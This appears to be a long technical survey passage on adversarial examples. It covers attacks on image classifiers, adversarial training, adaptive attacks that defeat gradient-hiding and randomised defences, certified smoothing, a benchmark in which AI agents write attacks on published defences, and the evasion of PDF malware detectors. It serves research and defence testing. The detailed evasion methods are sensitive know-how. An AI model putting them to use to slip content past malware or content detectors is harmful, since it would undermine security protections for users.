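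minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i before conversion to probabilities. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second is positive as long as some other label scores higher than t, and stops falling once t leads by κ. The last line keeps every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1 for any value of v the attacker tries, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

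The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to causing the wrong label relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the attack fails. If it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the wrong label and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value of c, raised c after a failure and lowered it after a success, and repeated this 20 times. They then rounded the pixels to values that an image file can store. Setting κ above zero produces more confident errors, which they used to transfer attacks from one model to another.

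Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the formula's second term. The changes found with the worst version were about three times as large as those found with the best. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier researchers had mostly used. This difference shows how easily a weak attack can make a model look safe. Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test a particular defence, and its drawback is that it can take up to 200,000 gradient steps for one image.

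These attacks use different measures of change. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel, as in the sign attacks. L2, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. A spammer who may alter at most k words has an L0 limit.

### Training on worst-case changes

Instead of the average loss on the collected examples, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

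minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Φ(x) of ℓ(f(x′; w), y) ]

Here Φ(x) is the perturbation set, for example all images whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most 8. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the designer solves the outer minimisation. If the designer could bring the whole expression close to zero, no perturbation in Φ(x) would fool the model on typical inputs.

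For each batch of training images, the program runs projected gradient descent against the current model, replaces the images with the altered versions, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them. It runs a new attack for each batch because the model has changed. A theorem by John Danskin justifies adjusting the parameters at the worst point, but only for smooth functions and exact worst cases, and neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

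Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack. Training on a mixture of original and attacked digits cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on digits with random changes of the same maximum size, and its error rate on attacked digits stayed between 86% and 90%. Most random changes hardly affect the score, so a model learns little from them about the rare ones that do.

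The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step changes could learn to handle only those and fail completely against attacks that take repeated steps. Network size mattered too. When they trained small networks against the stronger, repeated-step attack, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the ordinary task. Separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

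Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent with ε at 8. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. It also took several times more computation, because each update needs one gradient computation and the seven attack steps before it need seven more. On the much easier MNIST digits, the trained model kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

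Those results date from 2017 and are now of historical interest, but they were a large advance when an undefended network typically scored close to zero. They are upper limits on what the models could withstand, since a better attack might find changes that projected gradient descent missed. Designers who want a guarantee can use certified defences, which prove a lower limit, though usually a much weaker one.

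### Unforeseen attacks

Adversarial training covers the changes in Φ(x). In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined what happens with changes outside Φ(x). They used photographs from 100 categories to train 48 models against eight kinds of attack at various strengths, then compared how each model did against attacks it had not been trained against.

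The researchers used six attacks to represent those a designer might not foresee. One was an L1 attack and another warped the image. They devised the other four, which added fog, snow or a striped texture, or altered the compressed data of a JPEG file. In each case the attacker optimises the details, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Light snow optimised this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

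The scores below compare each model with models trained specifically against the attack being tested. A score of 100 means the model did as well as the specially trained ones.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
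| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Mild L∞ training also gave some protection against unforeseen attacks, tripling the average score against them. Past a certain point, training against larger L∞ changes improved the L∞ score but made the model worse at everything else. A designer who measured only L∞ robustness would choose the model with a limit of 16, although the one with a limit of 4 did better on both unaltered images and unforeseen attacks.

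Training against L2 attacks gave the best average score, 50.7. Adding L∞ attacks raised it only to 50.9 and doubled the computation. Models trained directly against a particular attack could score above 80 on it, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

Kang and colleagues also tested models trained without adversarial examples. One method, AugMix, randomly mixes simple alterations of each training image. It raised the average score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. These networks were trained on a larger set of photographs, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, varied random changes seem to give some protection without reducing accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the plain pixel noise in the 2014 experiment gave almost none.

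A real attacker can also pick whichever kind of change works best on a given image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 4, half of what Mądry and colleagues had used. A model trained against L∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ and an L1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L∞ change and a small rotation and shift.

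The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of change. For every training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one of each and trained on the more damaging one. This raised accuracy to 61.1% for the first pair and 65.7% for the second. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the model had trained on both kinds. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, because each needs its own attack.

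Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one artificial task no model can do well against both L∞ and L1 attacks. Every input in this task has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, which are poor predictors individually but good ones when added together. An L∞ attacker can shift all the weak features slightly, so that their sum indicates the wrong label, but cannot flip the strong one. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but this uses up the total change allowed, so the weak features stay as they were. Whichever features the model relies on, its error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

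Photographs are far more complicated than this, and the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for them. The conflict was much milder in the experiments, where models trained on several kinds of change typically had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models that specialised in one.

### What real attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether small changes to an image were the right threat to defend against. Dozens of papers had justified their defences on security grounds, and in nearly all of them the attacker was given a random image and could alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would face these limits and found no convincing example.

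Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright detector, but can crop the video or add a wide border because the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate the changes. A spammer who hides text in a picture can draw the picture from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition lock. None of these attackers has to stay within a set distance of a given starting image, though each has some other constraint, such as keeping the match watchable.

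The most popular example was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

The usual distance measures also poorly reflect what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change many pixel values by large amounts, which puts the shifted picture outside the permitted set.

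They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until one is misclassified. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%, so this attacker would succeed more than twice as often against the defended model.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the MNIST model from the same work, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit. They altered the background as much as they liked, requiring only that a person could still read the digit, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. This attack took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the model.

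Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. The one-step attack finds such errors. A designer should then decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up based on how often they expect attackers. In one published comparison, a robustly trained model was the better choice only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

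Small changes also make classifiers easier to test. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a computer can check thousands of altered images without a person labeling them. Goodfellow and colleagues intended this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged that the solutions had mostly not carried over.

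The best argument for the test is that it sets a minimum. An attacker who can change an image freely can also change it slightly, so a model that fails on slight changes will fail against this attacker too. This reasoning holds for someone who uploads image files and controls every pixel, but less well for someone standing in front of a camera. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) drew on an examination of deployed systems with millions of users and reported that most relevant attackers cannot make small, precise changes to a model's inputs and do not limit themselves to such changes. For those systems, failing the test does not prove that an attack is practical. Passing it proves little for any system, given how poorly the MNIST model did once the background could change.

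### Robust training and the proactive stance

Robust training and proactive security are easy to confuse because both involve attacking one's own model. The table compares two forms of robust training with testing led by an adversary model.

| | Training on noise or augmented data | Adversarial training | Adversary-led testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the changes? | The designer picks a type of random change, and chance picks each instance | The designer picks the perturbation set, and an algorithm searches it for the worst change | A tester in the attacker's role, guided by what the attacker wants, knows and can do |
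| Can the choice be revised? | Not during training | The individual changes adapt to the model, but the set stays fixed | Yes, including the limits on what the attacker may do |
| What is measured? | Average accuracy on changed inputs | Accuracy under the strongest attack found within the set | Whether the attacker reaches the goal, and at what cost |
| When does the work end? | When accuracy on held-out data stops improving | When accuracy on held-out attacked data stops improving | At no fixed point: it resumes when the system or the likely attacker changes |

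The columns differ mainly in how far the attacker can respond to the defence. Gilmer and colleagues observed that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Noise and augmentation prepare a model for this kind of attacker. Adversarial training prepares it for an attacker who studies the model but stays within the designer's limits. In adversary-led testing, the testers can also question those limits. In the background attack on MNIST, for example, they decided that an attacker needed to preserve only the legibility of the digit, and dropped the rule that the defence depended on.

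The min-max formula also assumes that whatever hurts the defender helps the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview, gives the counterexample of an intruder at a secure building with face recognition. Being misidentified helps the intruder only if the system mistakes them for someone with permission to enter. An adversary model for the building would count only those errors, so robust accuracy would exaggerate the danger by counting every misidentification as a success for the attacker.

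Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to the deployed systems they tested, found that weaknesses often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these weaknesses. For instance, one model might fail to stop an invalid input, and later models would then process data they were never meant to handle. A perturbation set for a single classifier would not have included this kind of failure.

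Evtimov and colleagues noticed that even testers who knew every component and parameter of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt. A system could therefore stop answering after several suspicious inputs, which would make an attack slower and harder without any change to the model. In video, the altered objects fooled the classifier in some frames but not others, so inconsistent answers could warn of an attack. The researchers judged such defenses by how much work they create for an attacker.

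The two approaches can be combined. Gradient attacks are among the tester's standard tools, and if a proactive test shows that attackers can profit from uploading slightly altered images, adversarial training is a sensible countermeasure. Two laboratories can compare robust accuracy by running the same attack with the same limits. Proactive tests are harder to compare because they are open-ended and their results depend on the testers' skill and imagination. If the testers find no weakness, they may simply have missed one.

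Gilmer and colleagues suggested a compromise: hold back whole families of changes during training and use them only for testing. Kang and colleagues did this with their fog, snow and other attacks. They asked designers not to train on those attacks, because once a model has been prepared for them, they no longer test how it would cope with something new.

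## Image-classifier defences tested by attackers who know them

Many image defences fail even within the perturbation set that their designers chose. From 2017, researchers re-tested published defences by attacking them. They assumed an attacker who has the defence's code and parameters but cannot predict the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw. Such an attacker can design an adaptive attack for the particular defence, instead of running a static set of attacks that earlier researchers built for other models.

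### How a defence hides its gradients

A gradient attack relies on information about how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. If a defence makes that information useless, the attack fails and the designer may conclude that the model is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) how often this happens and how to bypass such defences.

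One of their cases was thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues that replaces each pixel value, between 0 and 1, with a row of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, digit k is 1 if the value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, and raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to 1. Each digit's slope is therefore zero except at the jump, where it does not exist, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow.

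Adversarial examples still exist, however. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.031 (8 on the scale from 0 to 255) can push a pixel across any threshold within that distance. With ten levels, about 56% of possible pixel values are that close to a threshold.

Buckman and colleagues knew that the digits had no useful gradient, so they devised their own attack on the encoded values. A model they adversarially trained with this attack kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, whereas Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for ordinary adversarial training.

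The adaptive attack runs the image forwards through the real encoding and the real network, to get the true loss. On the way back from the loss to the pixels, it replaces each digit's jump with a ramp:

forwards: digit k = 1 if x > k/10, otherwise 0

backwards: treat digit k as max(x − k/10, 0)

For a pixel at 0.66, the ramps for the first six digits have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0, so the pixel's approximate gradient is the sum of the loss gradients for those six digits. The attacker moves each pixel accordingly, pulls it back within the limit and repeats. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Using the ramps in both the forward and backward passes works much less well, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

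This attack cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained model from 80% to 30%. Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%. Adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the model had trained only against a weak attack. In the original results, adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker who couldn't see the model therefore did better than one who could, which was a clue that the original attack was weak.

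Athalye and colleagues list other signs of hidden gradients. One-step attacks may do better than repeated ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit, although such an attacker should be able to defeat any classifier.

A defence can also hide gradients by making random choices. The gradient may then differ greatly from one run to the next, so the attacker averages it over many runs. Other defences clean up an image by running a network repeatedly, which can make the gradient extremely small or large. The attacker can get around this by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

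### Re-testing published defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such defences. A detector is meant to recognise and reject altered images, which seemed easier than classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew its design but not its parameters.

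Six of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple data. One detector, trained to put adversarial digits in a separate category, caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images, but the informed attacker beat it every time with changes only about 10% larger than an undefended network required.

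Another detector worked on MNIST digits because their borders are almost always pure black and standard attacks happened to put faint marks there. It could not tell altered images from originals on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such borders.

The best of the ten defences switched off random parts of the network and rejected any image whose label varied from run to run. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. They then realised that their loss function mixed quantities on very different scales, and replaced it with one that favoured images that many fixed versions of the network would give the same wrong label. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, which people still could not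 see.

Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose those whose designers claimed, without proof, that they could withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and succeeded 45% of the time against the seventh. Three of the six used randomness. The designers of one had dismissed averaging over its random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues did it and reduced the accuracy to zero. The two defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. One of the seven was a detection method that its designers had not intended as a defence, so the count is slightly harsh.

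Designers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none of them tried adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether the newer defences were therefore sound. They picked thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They reported every defence they evaluated, but the sample was not random, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

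The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence relied on, and wrote the simplest loss function that would target it. They then ran the attack, looked at how it failed, and revised it. They insisted that a higher loss should always mean a better attack, because otherwise even a search that finds the highest possible loss may end at an image that does not fool the classifier.

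One of the thirteen defences added random noise to an image and checked whether its label scores changed. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either very close to the boundary between categories or classified with unusual confidence, and the test could catch both. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another category and altered the attacked image until the network gave both the same scores. Detection fell from a reported 71.4% to 17%, and to zero once they also averaged over the noise.

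Another defence was so random that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. An attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defence mislabelled it.

The table gives four results from the 2018 and 2020 re-tests. The first three are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

| Defence | What it does | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
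|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns pixel values into on/off digits | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |

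k-Winners-Take-All was designed to hide the gradients by making the loss jump at the slightest change in the input. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random nearby points at each of 100 steps, or two million points per image. This takes a lot of computation, but Athalye and colleagues had already argued that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust. Their argument holds for claims about what an attacker can achieve within the perturbation set, but the computation required may still matter for a real system, whose attackers have limited budgets.

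Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

Newer systems have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. Each page was first compressed as a JPEG, which takes little computation and is a way of removing adversarial changes. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. Both figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be chance.

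### What standard attack suites catch

Re-testing defences by hand takes experts a long time, and designers who test their own work have little reason to look hard for its flaws. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a partial remedy. It runs four attacks whose settings the designer doesn't have to choose, and counts a model as correct on an image only if all four fail.

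Two of the attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps and, when progress stalls, halve the step size and go back to the best image found so far. One also uses a new loss function that gets around a simple way of hiding gradients.

Suppose a network gives its top three labels scores of 10, 8 and 4. The usual loss turns these into probabilities, and the top label gets about 88%. Now multiply every score by 100. The network makes exactly the same decisions, but the top label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein used a ratio instead:

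loss = −(correct label's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3 before the multiplication and −(1,000 − 800)/(1,000 − 400) = −1/3 after it, so the trick no longer works.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It can therefore expose weaknesses in some defences that hide their gradients.

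Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two scored lower than their designers had reported, and 13 lost more than 10%. The suite became the basis of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. AutoAttack has made results comparable and prevents designers from getting a good score just by choosing a bad step size for the attack.

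Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a weak defence can pass it. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built an example in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small noise-removing network in front of a classifier and trained it briefly, in very small steps. This hid the gradients, although every part of the model was smooth. They also made three such models and picked one at random for each query, which hindered Square Attack as well. When the classifiers were adversarially trained, the combination had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

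RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so this model could not have topped the leaderboard. But designers can still run AutoAttack privately on a randomised model, and Boytsov and colleagues found that the warning AutoAttack prints is easy to miss. Once everyone uses the same four attacks in AutoAttack, they become a static set that designers can tune their defences to. To prevent this tuning, RobustBench's organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

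### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an image within a stated set can alter its label. The proof doesn't rely on any attack having failed, so a better attack cannot overturn it. Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for large networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method's guarantee for L2 changes.

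The defender takes any classifier and adds random noise to the image many times. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. Let p be the probability of that label, and let N(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If an attacker changes the image by r, the probability of the same label is still at least

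N( N⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂ / σ )

The label cannot change while this is above one half, which gives a safe radius of

R = σ × N⁻¹(p)

This holds because noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily if the change is small compared with the noise. The classifier receives many of the same inputs in both cases and has to give them the same labels. The formula describes exactly the worst case, which is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

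For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". N⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.64. If an attacker makes a change of size 0.4, the classifier will still label at least N(1.28 − 0.8) = 68% of the copies "cat". At size 0.64 that minimum falls to 50%, so "cat" is no longer guaranteed to be the most common label.

In practice the defender has to estimate p from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits R to about 1.23. More noise would raise the limit but also make the picture harder to recognise.

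The guarantee covers only the chosen perturbation set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the standard L∞ attack from the previous section can change each of them by 8 out of 255. Changing them all by that much gives an L2 change of 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.64. Spread evenly, that radius allows changes of only about 3 out of 255 per value. Shifting or rotating the picture may also take it outside the radius.

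A certificate also applies to the image that the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered. It guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but look natural, so that the defence certifies a wrong label. The attack does this without contradicting the theorem behind the certificate.

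Certified defences have therefore ended the cycle of attack and repair only within narrow limits. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training, which has no proof behind it, against large changes to CIFAR-10 images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded in May 2026 that no defence yet combines proof, practical robustness and scalability. Results are more discouraging when defences are tested against several kinds of change. Auto-ART cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths in which accuracy under the worst combination was below random guessing.

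### Agents that write the attacks

People already leave the search for adversarial images to computers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms break image defences far more effectively than people working by hand, whereas expert humans still outdid automated attacks on language models. With image defences, a person still had to understand the defence and write the attack code. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this part "cannot be automated".

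To measure how well AI agents can break image-classifier defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*. Starting from 612,495 research papers, they used two automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences, then picked out 211 varied ones with public code. Most of that code did not run even after several hours of effort. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

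For each defence, the agent gets the code, a correct way to run it and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, with the changes kept within a fixed L∞ limit. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. This makes the score objective, although Carlini and colleagues warn that their copies of the defences may not be the best version of each.

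General-purpose coding agents at first broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked in four stages. In the March 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack work on 11, or 21% of the total. It typically got stuck on old or untidy code, or on a component with no gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow. The agent also never found the remedy when an attack had a gradient that did not point in a useful direction, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had solved in 2018.

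Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. In the revised version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents combined broke 37%. Judging the danger from the exercises alone would have meant greatly overestimating what the agents could do with real code.

These scores are for models from 2025, and current agents could probably do much better. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents searching for new attacks on language models had found some that beat more than 30 existing methods, and proposed that any defence should at least be tested against this kind of search. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses language models to choose and combine attacks on deepfake detectors during the attack itself.

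The attempts were also cheap, costing $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees per defence. At the lower price and a 13% success rate, a working attack on a real defence costs about $4. Researchers have had little incentive to break defences one at a time, because their colleagues rarely consider a single break publishable. An agent could check every new defence before publication, including obscure ones that no expert would spend a week on.

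The designer learns that the defence is weak if the agent breaks it, but learns much less if the agent fails, since even the combined agents of July 2025 failed to break most of the real defences. Designers may also start tuning their defences to whichever agent is popular, as they could with AutoAttack.

The lower price also helps attackers, who could spend a few dollars on attacking a small company's image filter even if it may not be worth an expert's time. However, the benchmark's agents had the defence's code and parameters, while an outsider attacking a private system would usually have to build a substitute model or send many queries. A company that runs the same agent on its own system before release has full access and can fix what it finds. It loses much of that advantage if it publishes the model, or if it copies a published defence and never tests it.

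## Attacks on PDF malware detectors

A malicious PDF typically contains JavaScript or other code that exploits a flaw in the program used to open it, then downloads more malware. To get such a file past a detector, the attacker has to make it look legitimate without breaking the exploit. Malware authors were already trying this by hand. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) describe malicious PDFs from a public archive that malware authors had deliberately malformed so that detectors would have difficulty reading them but victims' PDF readers could still open them. From 2013, researchers published automated attacks on detectors that learn from data.

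### From a file to a list of numbers

A PDF consists mainly of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. The objects refer to one another and form a tree. Detectors summarise these contents as features, usually without opening the document, because opening each file and watching what it does takes much longer.

Most of the experiments use two research detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate uses 202 features, including the number of fonts, the file size and the length of the author's name. Its score is the share of its 1,000 decision trees that classify the file as malicious. Hidost checks for 6,087 common paths through the PDF's tree of objects, and each feature is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 if not. Both detectors were about 99% accurate or better in ordinary tests.

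If z is a file and φ is the program that computes its features, then x = φ(z). An attack in feature space finds a list of numbers x′ that the detector accepts, but there may be no file z′ for which φ(z′) = x′. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov gave an example in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. In their attack, x′ specified a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters but had a total length of zero. The file they built had a size of 26,782 bytes and an 11-character author's name.

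Even if a matching file exists, it may be harmless, because an attack that removes the features most typical of malware may also remove the exploit.

### The gradient attack of 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, attacked detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a PDF. Let g(x) be the detector's score, which is positive for files it considers malicious. The attacker solves

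minimise g(x) − (λ/n) × [ k(x, x₁) + k(x, x₂) + … + k(x, xₙ) ]

subject to: d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, and no feature of x is below its value in x⁰

Here x⁰ is the original malicious file and x₁ to xₙ are legitimate files. The distance d is the total difference in keyword counts, so d_max is the maximum number of keywords that the attacker may add. The last condition rules out removing keywords, because Biggio and colleagues assumed that removing an object would probably corrupt the file. The PDF format makes it easy to add objects.

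The bracketed sum measures how closely x resembles legitimate files, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h). Without it, the attacker follows only the gradient of the detector's score, as in the image attacks, and may end up far from any file in the training data, where the score may be unreliable or too flat to give a direction to follow. The sum pulls the search towards legitimate files, and λ sets how strongly. Biggio and colleagues used λ = 500, h = 10 and the 50 nearest legitimate files. With these values, a legitimate file 10 keywords away lowers the total by 3.7 and one 30 keywords away lowers it by 0.5, so the nearest files matter most.

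The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDFs, half for training and half for testing, with each detector set to block 0.5% of legitimate files. An attacker with full knowledge almost always got past a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. As in the attack on linear spam filters, the best strategy was to keep adding the keyword whose weight helped the attacker most. Evading non-linear support vector machines took somewhat more keywords.

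Neural networks at first seemed much more robust only because their scores were nearly flat for most malicious files. Evasion became far more common once the attacker added the term that pulled files towards legitimate ones. Against linear detectors, the same term made the attack less effective because it made the path to evasion less direct.

In the partial-knowledge version, a transfer attack, the attacker knew the features and the type of detector but not its parameters or training data. With a substitute detector trained on just 100 files labelled by the real detector, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

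Biggio and colleagues altered feature values and argued that building the corresponding files would be straightforward. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) lists this as an assumption of the attack, and reports that the attack and its variants have evaded detectors for Windows programs, Android apps and Flash files. The assumption is plausible for keyword counts, because an attacker can easily add a keyword to a PDF, but much less plausible for PDFrate, whose features depend heavily on one another.

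### A test of PDFrate in service

PDFrate was available as an online service, and Šrndić and Laskov tested it with real files. They reconstructed 135 of its 202 features from published descriptions and found a way to modify 68. They could set 35 of these freely but could only increase the other 33.

Šrndić and Laskov's method relied on a difference in how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers read files. To save time, PDFrate searched the raw bytes of the whole file, while a reader uses an index to find the objects it needs and ignores everything else. Text added to an ignored part of the file therefore changed PDFrate's features without affecting the exploit. When no file could have the combination of feature values the attack required, they built the closest one they could. A separate malware-analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

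Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially easy for it to recognise. PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. They then tried the 2013 gradient attack, using a substitute detector, and a simpler mimicry attack, which copied as many features as possible from a legitimate file. For each malicious file, they mimicked 30 legitimate files and submitted the version that did best against a local detector.

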